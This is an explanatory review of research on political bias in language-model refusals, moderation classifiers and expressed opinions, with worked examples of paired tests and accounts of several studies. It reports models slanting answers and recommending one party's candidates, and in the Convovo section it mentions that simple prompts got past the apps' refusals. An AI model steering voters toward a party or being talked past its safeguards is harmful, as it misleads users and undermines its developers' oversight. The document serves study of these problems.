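# Political asymmetries in language-model refusals and content-moderation classifiers: what has been measured and what it implies for judging manipulation

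## What is measured: refusals, flags and expressed opinions

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies sell them as assistants that answer questions and draft documents, and online platforms use the same technology to screen what people post. Both uses raise political issues. An assistant might write a campaign speech for one party but decline to write one for its rival, and a screening tool might allow an insult against one group but block the same insult against another. Researchers have spent several years studying whether such differences exist, how large they are and whom they affect.

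Researchers have measured three things: whether an assistant refuses a request, whether a moderation classifier flags a text, and which opinions a model expresses when asked. A finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the others. For example, a model could give left-of-centre answers to a questionnaire and still write equally good leaflets for both parties.

### Refusals, flags and opinions

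Studies differ on what counts as a refusal beyond a reply that explicitly declines the task. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also counts replies in which the assistant claims to have no views, deflects, or presents both sides without endorsing either. Under that rule, a long and informative essay on abortion is a refusal if the user asked whether abortion should be legal and the essay never answers. A study that counts only explicit declines would count the same essay as help. Both rules are defensible, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

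A moderation classifier is a model that scores a text for categories such as hate or violence. OpenAI offers a free one with typical output: an overall yes-or-no verdict, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not a measure of severity, so a mild threat can score higher than a grave one written in coded language.

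OpenAI's "hate" category covers content based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, but not political affiliation. Hateful content about any other group (OpenAI's example is chess players) is classed as "harassment". A researcher who compares a religious group with a political party on the hate score alone is therefore comparing a group that the category covers with one that it leaves out.

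A site turns a classifier's scores into decisions by setting a threshold, the score above which it acts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which the site sends a comment to the classifier, receives the scores, and applies its own threshold and sanction. The sanction may be deletion, an age barrier, a temporary hold, a warning label or a place in a human reviewer's queue. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The choice of threshold can change the gap that a study measures. Suppose a sentence scores 0.54 when it names one group and 0.46 when it names another. A site with a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the first version, while a site using the same classifier with a threshold of 0.6 passes both. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that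 policies built on its scores may need recalibrating, so a site's standard may change even if its threshold doesn't.

Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, distinguish moderation endpoints such as OpenAI's, general-purpose language models prompted to judge a text, and specialised services such as Google's Perspective API, for years a standard tool for scoring the toxicity of comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the deprecation of Perspective as part of a wider move towards language models that receive a policy in ordinary prose and interpret it case by case. A written policy cannot anticipate every edge case, so the model has to resolve the ambiguities itself. Anyone testing such a model therefore has to keep the policy's wording constant, along with the other settings.

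Researchers measure a model's expressed opinions by asking it questions. They either use survey questions and compute the model's opinion alignment, meaning how closely its answers match those of a given group of people, or ask an open question and place the answer on a scale. Timoneda's scale for abortion runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Averages on such scales can mislead badly, because assistants that behave very differently can get the same score. If equal numbers of liberals and conservatives use each assistant, one that never commits itself, and whose refusals are scored at the midpoint, averages 5. So does one that gives everyone the same moderate answer, and so does one that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1. Timoneda therefore analyses refusals separately and leaves them out of the main opinion score.

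Studies often collect tens of thousands of replies, and most recent ones score them with an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers against written instructions. The judge may have its own political lean or favour answers from its developer's models. Timoneda uses two judges from different companies, drops the answers on which they disagree, and has a human coder annotate a subsample of 700. Timoneda also recomputes the results under each judge alone, because both judges are among the models being tested. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people apply the judge's rubric without knowing which model had written each answer.

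Raw agreement overstates how reliable judges are when one label dominates. Suppose two judges each mark 10 percent of replies as refusals and agree on 90 percent of all replies. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still be expected to agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

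### From the model to the product

Timoneda uses "model" only for the trained network and "AI system" for the whole product, which includes the model and everything a developer adds around it. People who say "the model refused" were using the whole product, so the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know where a political difference comes from.

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then show it examples of good replies, ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt, and adjust the model towards the kind that ranked well. A political asymmetry can come from the original text, the raters' preferences, or the rules the developer wrote for the raters. The developer may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A separate classifier may screen the request before it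 reaches the model, and a filter may change the answer before it reaches the user. Any of these layers can produce a refusal. Expressed opinions come mostly from training and the system prompt, and a flag comes from a classifier and its threshold. Developers disclose only part of how these layers work, so outsiders usually cannot tell which one was responsible.

With Claude, Anthropic's family of models, it can be hard to tell which system produced a response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign work can trigger some of them. A declined request returns a response labeled "refusal", usually with a category such as cyber or biological harm. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself, but both carry the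 same label, so developers must check the category to tell them apart. Developers can also have declined requests sent automatically to a different Claude model. The response names the model that answered, but a researcher who doesn't check that field may credit one model with another's reply.

Most studies reach these systems through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive text back, while ordinary users type into a website or phone app. Klem and Peters say the app may add further instructions, safety mechanisms, memory of earlier chats, and routing, which sends different requests to different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms part of this for Claude. Its apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes only one version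 of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. A tester who pastes the published text into an API request therefore reproduces, at best, part of the app.

The main reasons not to test the app directly are that doing so is slow and that companies discourage it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tried to automate the websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, but were locked out and entered their 100 test statements by hand. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did automate the process, at no more than 150 queries in three hours. They opened a fresh browser for each query, switched off memory, and submitted each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other so that the model would not be updated in between. Even so, they could not verify that both were running the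 same version of the model, because companies do not generally reveal it. Updates are a problem for API studies too. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that many updates are unannounced, so a model can change while its name stays the same.

An API result is evidence of how the model behaves under the test's settings, but weaker evidence of what voters will see on their phones.

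### The paired test

The simplest way to look for unequal treatment is to collect real texts about two groups and compare how often a classifier flags them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this comparison relies on human labels, which may be biased, and assumes that the two collections are alike. If one contains more borderline cases or has a higher base rate (the share of texts that really break the rule), the flag rates will differ even if the classifier is unbiased.

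A paired test removes the problem by changing one thing only. It runs as follows.

1. The researcher writes a sentence or request that names a group, party or side.
2. The researcher makes a twin by swapping that name for another and leaving every other word alone.
3. Both versions go to the same system under the same settings, each in a fresh conversation, so that neither can influence the other.
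4. A fixed rule turns each response into a yes or a no: flagged or not, refused or not.
5. The researcher counts how many pairs received the same verdict and how many split, and in which direction.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because a swap is fair only if the correct verdict stays the same. To train its moderation model, OpenAI built sentences with an empty slot for the subject. The sentences were hateful with a demographic group in the slot but harmless with a random object such as a black blanket, so the verdicts should differ. Political swaps are harder to judge. "Explain why Democrats favour stricter gun laws" and the same request about Republicans differ by one word, but the second has a doubtful premise, so an assistant may object to it for the sake of accuracy rather than out of favouritism.

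### An invented example

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 pairs of sentences through a classifier, and the two sentences in each pair are identical except that one names group A and the other names group B.

| | B version flagged | B version passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version flagged | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| A version passed | 40 | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 42 percent of the sentences about A and 34 percent of those about B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

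The 8-point gap comes entirely from the 160 split pairs, in which the name changed the classifier's decision, so only those pairs provide information about unequal treatment. The 300 pairs flagged in both versions add equally to each side's count, and the 540 pairs that passed in both versions add to neither. The difference is therefore 120 − 40 = 80 flags out of 1,000 pairs. If a much stricter classifier had flagged both versions of 700 pairs and neither version of 140, with the same 160 split pairs, the rates would have been 82 and 74 percent, and the gap would still have been 8 points.

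They also determine how far to trust the result. If the name made no difference on average, splits would fall either way like tosses of a fair coin, about 80 to each side. A count of 120 against 40 is more than six standard deviations from that, so chance is not a serious explanation. With *b* pairs flagged only for A, *c* only for B, and *n* pairs in all, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{160-6.4}}{1000}\approx 0.0124.$$

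Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.4 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 5.6 to 10.4 points. If the researcher had used two unrelated sets of 1,000 sentences and found the same rates, the margin would have been about 4.2 points. Pairing is more precise because it cancels out the differences between one sentence and the next.

Many studies report an odds ratio beside the gap or in place of it. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged texts divided by the number that passed, which is 420/580, or 0.72, for A and 340/660, or 0.52, for B. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, where 1 would mean equal treatment. A second version, for paired data, divides the split pairs directly, 120/40, and gives 3. Both are correct, but 1.4 compares the two groups across all the sentences, while 3 compares the two directions among only the sentences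 where the name mattered. Readers should therefore check which ratio "three times the odds" refers to. Odds ratios also make small differences between rare events look large. A rise from 1 to 2 percent gives a ratio of about 2, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent, also one point, gives 1.04.

The interval treats the pairs as independent, but 1,000 pairs built from 20 sentence templates are not. Klem and Peters collected several responses to each prompt, which are not independent either, so they group them by prompt in their calculations. Assistants, unlike most classifiers, can also answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some splits are noise. This noise falls equally in both directions, so it widens the interval without creating a gap. Running the prompts repeatedly shows how much of it there is.

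The gap also doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The 120 sentences flagged only for A may be acceptable, in which case the classifier should have passed them (over-moderation), or they may break the rule, in which case it should have flagged the B versions too (under-moderation). Deciding between these requires a separate judgement about each sentence.

### Why uneven standards matter

People are asking AI systems to decide what to shield them from. Yphtach Lelkes, quoted by the Annenberg School for Communication, calls technology companies the "de facto arbiters" of permissible speech online and complains that they lack any consistent standard. Some proposals would go beyond hate and threats to a manipulation filter, which would block, label or summarise messages to protect a person from manipulation. If the filter caught one party's manipulative appeals more readily than the other's,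 it would protect its users better against that party, and they would have trouble noticing because they could not compare messages they never saw.

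## The view that these systems favour one political side

In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, David Rozado, a researcher at a New Zealand institute of technology, ran thousands of insults through OpenAI's moderation classifier. He published the results that March in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that promotes economic choice and individual responsibility. He argued that OpenAI's products were politically biased because ChatGPT gave left-of-centre answers to political questions and the classifier flagged insults about some groups but passed the same insults about others.

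A company can sincerely aim for neutrality and still sell a product that treats one side better, so the view doesn't depend on a conspiracy. People who hold it object to the unequal treatment because they believe the public increasingly relies on these products for information, and because the companies describe them as neutral.

### Rozado's test of the moderation system

Rozado put each of 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour into 19 sentence templates, which gave 6,764 sentences about each group. Only the group's name changed between sets, so this was a large paired test. Lists as short as 26 adjectives and as long as 820 gave similar results.

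Rozado tested 78 labels covering sex, race, religion, disability, weight, wealth, education and politics. Insults about "disabled people" received the highest average hate score, followed by those about "Blacks" and "gay people". "Wealthy people" came last. Women ranked 21st and men 51st. He says the order mostly follows the left's idea of which groups are vulnerable, but insults about white people scored slightly higher than insults about Native Americans, and poor people ranked only 56th. "African Americans" ranked 19th although "Blacks" ranked second, which suggests that the classifier was partly reacting to particular words.

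The political labels all ranked in the lower half, but in every pair the left-wing label ranked above its right-wing counterpart: liberals above conservatives, leftists above rightists, and Democrats (72nd) above Republicans (77th, just ahead of the wealthy). This result best supports the view that these systems favour one political side. OpenAI could defend a high score for insults about disabled people by arguing that they need more protection, but as Rozado points out, few people regard Democrats as a disadvantaged group.

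The party gap was small, however. The party label accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8 percent for the choice between women and men. The adjectives and templates accounted for the rest. Rozado's charts also show average scores rather than flags, so readers can't tell from them how many more insults about Republicans a website would have let through.

These results predate the moderation model OpenAI introduced in September 2024, which is built on GPT-4o and can score images as well as text. OpenAI's current hate category leaves out political affiliation, so we would learn little from repeating Rozado's party comparison on today's hate score. His results are evidence that a widely used classifier once had a partisan gap, but not that its successor has one.

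### ChatGPT's answers

Rozado also gave ChatGPT 15 questionnaires that classify people's political views. Fourteen placed its answers on the left and one called them moderate. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which describes a study that also used such questionnaires, calls them an "imperfect proxy" that oversimplifies people's beliefs. Rozado also complained that ChatGPT mostly claimed to have no politics when he asked.

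He wants AI systems to stay neutral on most questions of value. He doesn't mind an assistant saying that vaccines don't cause autism, because the evidence supports it, but he objects to one taking a position on abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty, which he thinks evidence can't settle.

Rozado also showed how easily a developer can change a model's political lean. He trained one of OpenAI's models on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell. The computing cost less than $300, and the resulting model, "RightWingGPT," consistently gave right-of-centre answers. Rozado presents this as a warning that anyone could cheaply build an echo chamber for their own side.

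### Comparing models with real people

An answer can be scored as left-leaning on a questionnaire even if no group of voters would give it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore compared models directly with people. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research surveys, each answered by thousands of Americans, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option, rather than a single written answer, so that they could compare this distribution with the answers of the US public or of any of 60 demographic groups.

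They define the alignment between two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$, over a set of questions $Q$, as

$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right].$$

Here *N* is the number of answer options and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option gives a distance of 1, and moving it by two options gives a distance of 2. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so each question scores between 0 (complete opposition) and 1 (a perfect match).

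The score depends on the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount", the next option, scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation and compare them separately.

Real groups are usually divided. Suppose 40 percent of a group choose option A, 30 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D, while a model gives the same options 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The running totals are 40, 70 and 90 for the group and 10, 30 and 60 for the model. They differ by 30, 40 and 30 points, which add up to 100 points, or a distance of 1.0. The alignment is 1 − 1.0/3, or about 0.67.

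On this measure, a model with no opinion, which gave each option 25 percent, would score 0.83 against this group. A model that always chose A, the group's favourite answer, would score only 0.67, the same as the model with the reversed opinions. A fall in alignment therefore doesn't prove that a model has moved away from a group, since the model's answers may only have become more definite. Comparing how well a single model matches different groups is safer.

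Santurkar and colleagues report these scores for four OpenAI models. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict internet text and adapted the other three using human feedback.

| Ideology of respondents | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
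| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The davinci model matched moderates best and fitted liberals and conservatives almost equally well. The later text-davinci-003 matched liberals best and very conservative people worst, and was 0.038 closer to liberals than to conservatives. AI21's models shifted in the same direction but by less. The j1-grande model was 0.014 closer to conservatives, while the version with human feedback was 0.008 closer to liberals. OpenAI's smallest model, ada, didn't shift. The original and adapted versions were both about 0.01 closer to conservatives. The companies didn't fully disclose how they trained these models, so none of these comparisons is a clean before-and-after test.

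Human feedback also moved the models towards the opinions of educated and wealthy people. All nine models matched some large groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people.

A difference of 0.038 is modest, about a ninth of a step on a four-option question. But it is an average over surveys that also covered subjects such as health and privacy, so the differences on partisan issues could be larger. The lean also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers about religion. On some questions its answers were much more uniform than the public's. For example, its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99 percent.

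The study supports the claim that human feedback moved several models of that period to the left, though it doesn't show a large shift. In a later study of ChatGPT, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) also report a "concerning misalignment" between its values and those of the average American.

### OpenAI's own figures

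OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, estimates from a sample of real conversations that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. It also reports that GPT-5 models showed 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but did worse on emotionally charged ones. Their most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, and matching the charged language in prompts.

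MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group that accuses ChatGPT of "leftist bias", rejected these assurances within days. It argues that ChatGPT is "biased at its core" because OpenAI signed far more training deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones, but such deals are weak evidence about what a model writes.

A better reason to be cautious about the 0.01 percent figure is that it is a share of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often users encounter bias when they ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the figure would amount to 1 percent of political responses, and if one in a thousand did, 10 percent.

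### The Washington Post test

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six newer models political questions for the Washington Post. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. One was about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court case that loosened limits on corporate election spending. Schaul used the API and told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

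Business Today gives the full breakdown for four of the models, in percentages of answers:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7 | 93 | 0 |

OpenAI's model endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college, and it argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the left-only shares for the other two models at 70 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 50 percent for Arya. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles". Even a company that tries to build a conservative model may therefore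 not get one.

The percentages are based on 30 questions per model, so GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. A different set of questions would be unlikely to reverse a result that lopsided. Grok's lean to the left is much less secure, because it gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only answers. Claude's count of left-only answers differs from Grok's by only one. Schaul asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable, but repeating the same questions doesn't show whether different ones would give similar results.

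Some of the labels are also questionable. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The other models could not count as balanced on that question because they didn't argue for a policy that many conservatives would also reject. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

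The companies disputed the findings. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate them and that it built ChatGPT "to be objective by default". Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room to give context.

An independent replication casts doubt on OpenAI's reply but supports Anthropic's. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published in 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the Post's test. It reports similar results for GPT-5.5 with the Post's instructions, but without them the left-only share fell to 34 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for Claude. LLM judges also rated the overall leaning of responses. They placed 67 percent of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, though only about 11 percent were solidly left. For Claude, 16 percent were left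 of centre and none solidly so. The criticism therefore concerns the size of GPT-5.5's lean more than its direction.

### A test with opposite results

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for voting advice on the coming US elections for Congress and state governorships. The two models gave opposite answers. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Convovo asked each model whom to vote for in a given race and told it to name one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web.

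Convovo asked each model three times about each of 479 races, for 1,437 answers per model, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Reports of the test said that GPT chose Democrats 97 percent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92 percent of the time.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
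| Chose another candidate | 13 | 24 |

The published percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. GPT chose Democrats in 75 percent of all answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 66 percent. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

This is unusually direct evidence of favouritism, because a recommendation to vote for the Democrat needs no interpretation, whereas readers can dispute whether opposition to the death penalty is "left-leaning". It also counts against any claim that language models always favour the left. If both results hold up, the party recommended to a voter depends heavily on which company's model they ask.

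OpenAI replied that the test used a developer API with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ordinary users have a different experience. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did decline the same question at first, so the result may not reflect ordinary use. But Parikh says simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same recommendations.

林 then repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. He reports that in a later run on all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43.

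Parikh concludes that GPT has "mostly decided already", while Grok's preference comes from what it searches for and reads. Grok's sources are consistent with this, since it cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers. But the comparison changed two things at once, removing search and supplying names. Grok's requests also included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't see, and these may have contained instructions.

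The searches also suggest how a model could favour a side without recommending anyone. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents. Parikh expects such biases to appear in more general conversations about an election, IBTimes UK reports. A voter who asked only what the main issues were might get a different list from each model.

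### The view as federal policy

The US government adopted a version of this view in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into their output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that agencies should write both principles into their contracts.

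The order covers only what the government buys, so a company may still sell a slanted chatbot to the public. It also prohibits *intentional* partisanship, and none of these tests measures intent. A model could give 24 left-only answers out of 30 and still comply if its developer did not intend the slant.

Critics worry more about how the government might use the order than about its wording. Schaul reports that Democrats fear it could tilt AI to the right. The LessWrong author thinks that exaggerated claims of left-wing bias help Trump coerce companies into skewing their models in his favour. The author also argues that evidence sometimes supports answers that testers score as left-leaning. For example, there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it. A model that reported this evidence would satisfy the principle of truth-seeking but could still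 look partisan.

Other critics object to neutrality as a goal. Schaul notes that many scholars consider political neutrality impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to help the stronger side. By that argument, Gemini's tendency to present both sides is itself political. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, calls neutrality "only one of the values that we actually care about" and worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

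Supporters of neutrality can answer that the public seems to want it. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers who wrote the Post's questions had earlier shown answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, said people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's position.

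## The view that unequal flagging follows from protective rules and unequal base rates

A system that applies one rule to everybody can still flag one side more often. The rule may protect some kinds of group but not others, or one side's supporters may break it more often. People who take this view accept that many of the measured gaps are real but dispute that a gap alone is evidence of favouritism.

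The explanation from protective rules applies to texts *about* a group, such as the insults that Rozado put through OpenAI's classifier, while the explanation from base rates applies to texts *by* a group's members, such as social media posts by Republicans and Democrats.

### Which groups the rules protect

Companies usually base their hate rules on a list of attributes. OpenAI's list leaves out political affiliation, and so do the definitions from Microsoft and Amazon, two other large companies that sell moderation alongside AI models. Microsoft defines its "Hate and Fairness" category as attacks on people or identity groups, or discriminatory language about them, because of certain attributes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a similar definition in *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a reference page for its filter settings.

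| Service | Attributes named in the hate category | Where an insult about a party belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | Harassment, which covers "any target" |
| Microsoft | Race, ethnicity, nationality, gender identity and expression, sexual orientation, religion, personal appearance and body size, disability status | The same category, at a severity that depends on the wording |
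| AWS | Race, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation, ability, national origin | Insults, which requires no identity |

OpenAI's list is closed, but the other two lists only give examples. Microsoft's includes the words "isn't limited to", and Microsoft illustrates medium severity with a sentence about not hiring old people, although age isn't on the list. A model trained on such a definition might therefore treat a political party as an identity group even though the definition doesn't mention parties.

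All three companies also have a rule that covers insults about parties, so the size of the gap depends on which categories a website acts on. Suppose a site deletes whatever OpenAI's classifier flags as hate but allows harassment, because its owners expect political argument to be rough. The site will delete "Catholics are parasites" and keep "Republicans are parasites", even though the classifier has made no mistake and nobody has favoured a party. If the site acted on the classifier's overall flag, it should delete both. Microsoft's customers make a similar choice based on severity. Microsoft rates general hate aimed at any individual or group as low severity, so a customer who blocks only medium and high severity will let it through.

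Protective rules may account for the two ends of Rozado's ranking, since disability is on OpenAI's current list and wealth isn't. They don't explain the gap between women and men, because the lists name attributes rather than particular groups, and gender covers men as well as women. None of the three definitions gives extra protection to groups with a history of mistreatment. Protective rules also can't explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans, since the list includes neither.

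### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Conservative politicians in the United States have long complained that social media companies punish their side more. In the 2024 vice-presidential debate, JD Vance accused big tech companies of "silencing their fellow citizens", according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* That same month, Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues published a study in *Nature* confirming that the punishments were unequal but offering another explanation.

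Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes the main test. The researchers randomly sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 at least once and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded which news sites these users linked to in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group (about 880 accounts) and 4.5 percent of the Biden group (about 200).

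To compare the two groups' behavior, the researchers chose the 20 highest-volume news sites in each of three classes: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. By their ratings, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

That will not persuade anyone who suspects fact-checkers of leaning left, so the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. These raters gave fairly high marks to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as the *New York Times*, and the lowest marks to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. The fourfold gap remained, and Reason notes that the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

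This check deals well with the objection that a left-leaning definition of misinformation created the difference in conduct. If it had, the difference should have disappeared when Republicans did the rating. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and people in 16 countries.

The study doesn't establish why Twitter suspended anyone. The researchers rated websites, and linking to an untrustworthy one didn't necessarily break Twitter's rules. The nine months also included the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, after which Twitter banned Trump, so it may have suspended some accounts for reasons unrelated to the news they shared. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, adds that the conservative accounts were estimated to be more likely to be bots,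 which is another possible reason. (Macpherson, who works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, mistakenly places the study on Facebook.) It is therefore partly a coincidence that the gaps in suspensions and links were both about fourfold.

Mosleh writes that the unequal suspensions are "not evidence of biased policies", but acknowledges that the analysis can't rule bias out. These statements are consistent because such a gap would appear with or without bias. His co-author David Rand says the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them. The researchers also caution that people who post election hashtags don't represent Americans in general, and that the pattern may differ at other times. The study doesn't show that conservatives are more gullible, since they may have seen more misinformation, perhaps because politicians on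 their side shared more of it.

A more direct test would compare people who behaved similarly. Macpherson describes a 2020 study of YouTube that attempted this. YouTube moderated comments on right-leaning videos more often, but those videos and comments also more often contained calls for violence, conspiracy theories or misinformation, or drew many dislikes. Once the researchers balanced these characteristics across the political spectrum, they found no significant difference in moderation.

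### Evidence without fact-checkers

Ratings of whole websites reveal little about individual posts, most of which contain no link. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) therefore uses Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to one another's posts. One user proposes a note and others vote on it. X rates the note "helpful" only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

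The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts on which users proposed notes. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70 percent were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times the Democratic share. The researchers inferred each poster's party from social connections, using a language model to settle disagreements between two methods. Either method alone gave a smaller ratio, 1.7 or 2.1, but Republicans still had the larger share.

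Many proposed notes are little more than partisan complaints. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, for example, and only 13 were rated helpful. Of the notes proposed on Republican posts, 10.4 percent were rated helpful, compared with 6.8 percent of those on Democratic posts. After the researchers accounted for topic, follower count and other characteristics of the poster, a note on a Republican's post still had 63 percent higher odds of being rated helpful. If Democrats had created the overall gap by reporting Republicans too eagerly, one would expect a smaller share of the notes on Republican posts to be rated helpful.

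In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share rose after Elon Musk bought the company. But this comparison doesn't account for how many people read the posts. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they would attract more notes even if they were no more misleading, and the 2.3 figure doesn't adjust for this.

According to MIT Sloan, Rand concludes that even a completely neutral policy against low-quality information would sanction conservatives more. He and other scholars presented their argument to the Federal Trade Commission when it asked for evidence that platforms restrict people because of their speech or affiliations.

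### One classifier, two base rates

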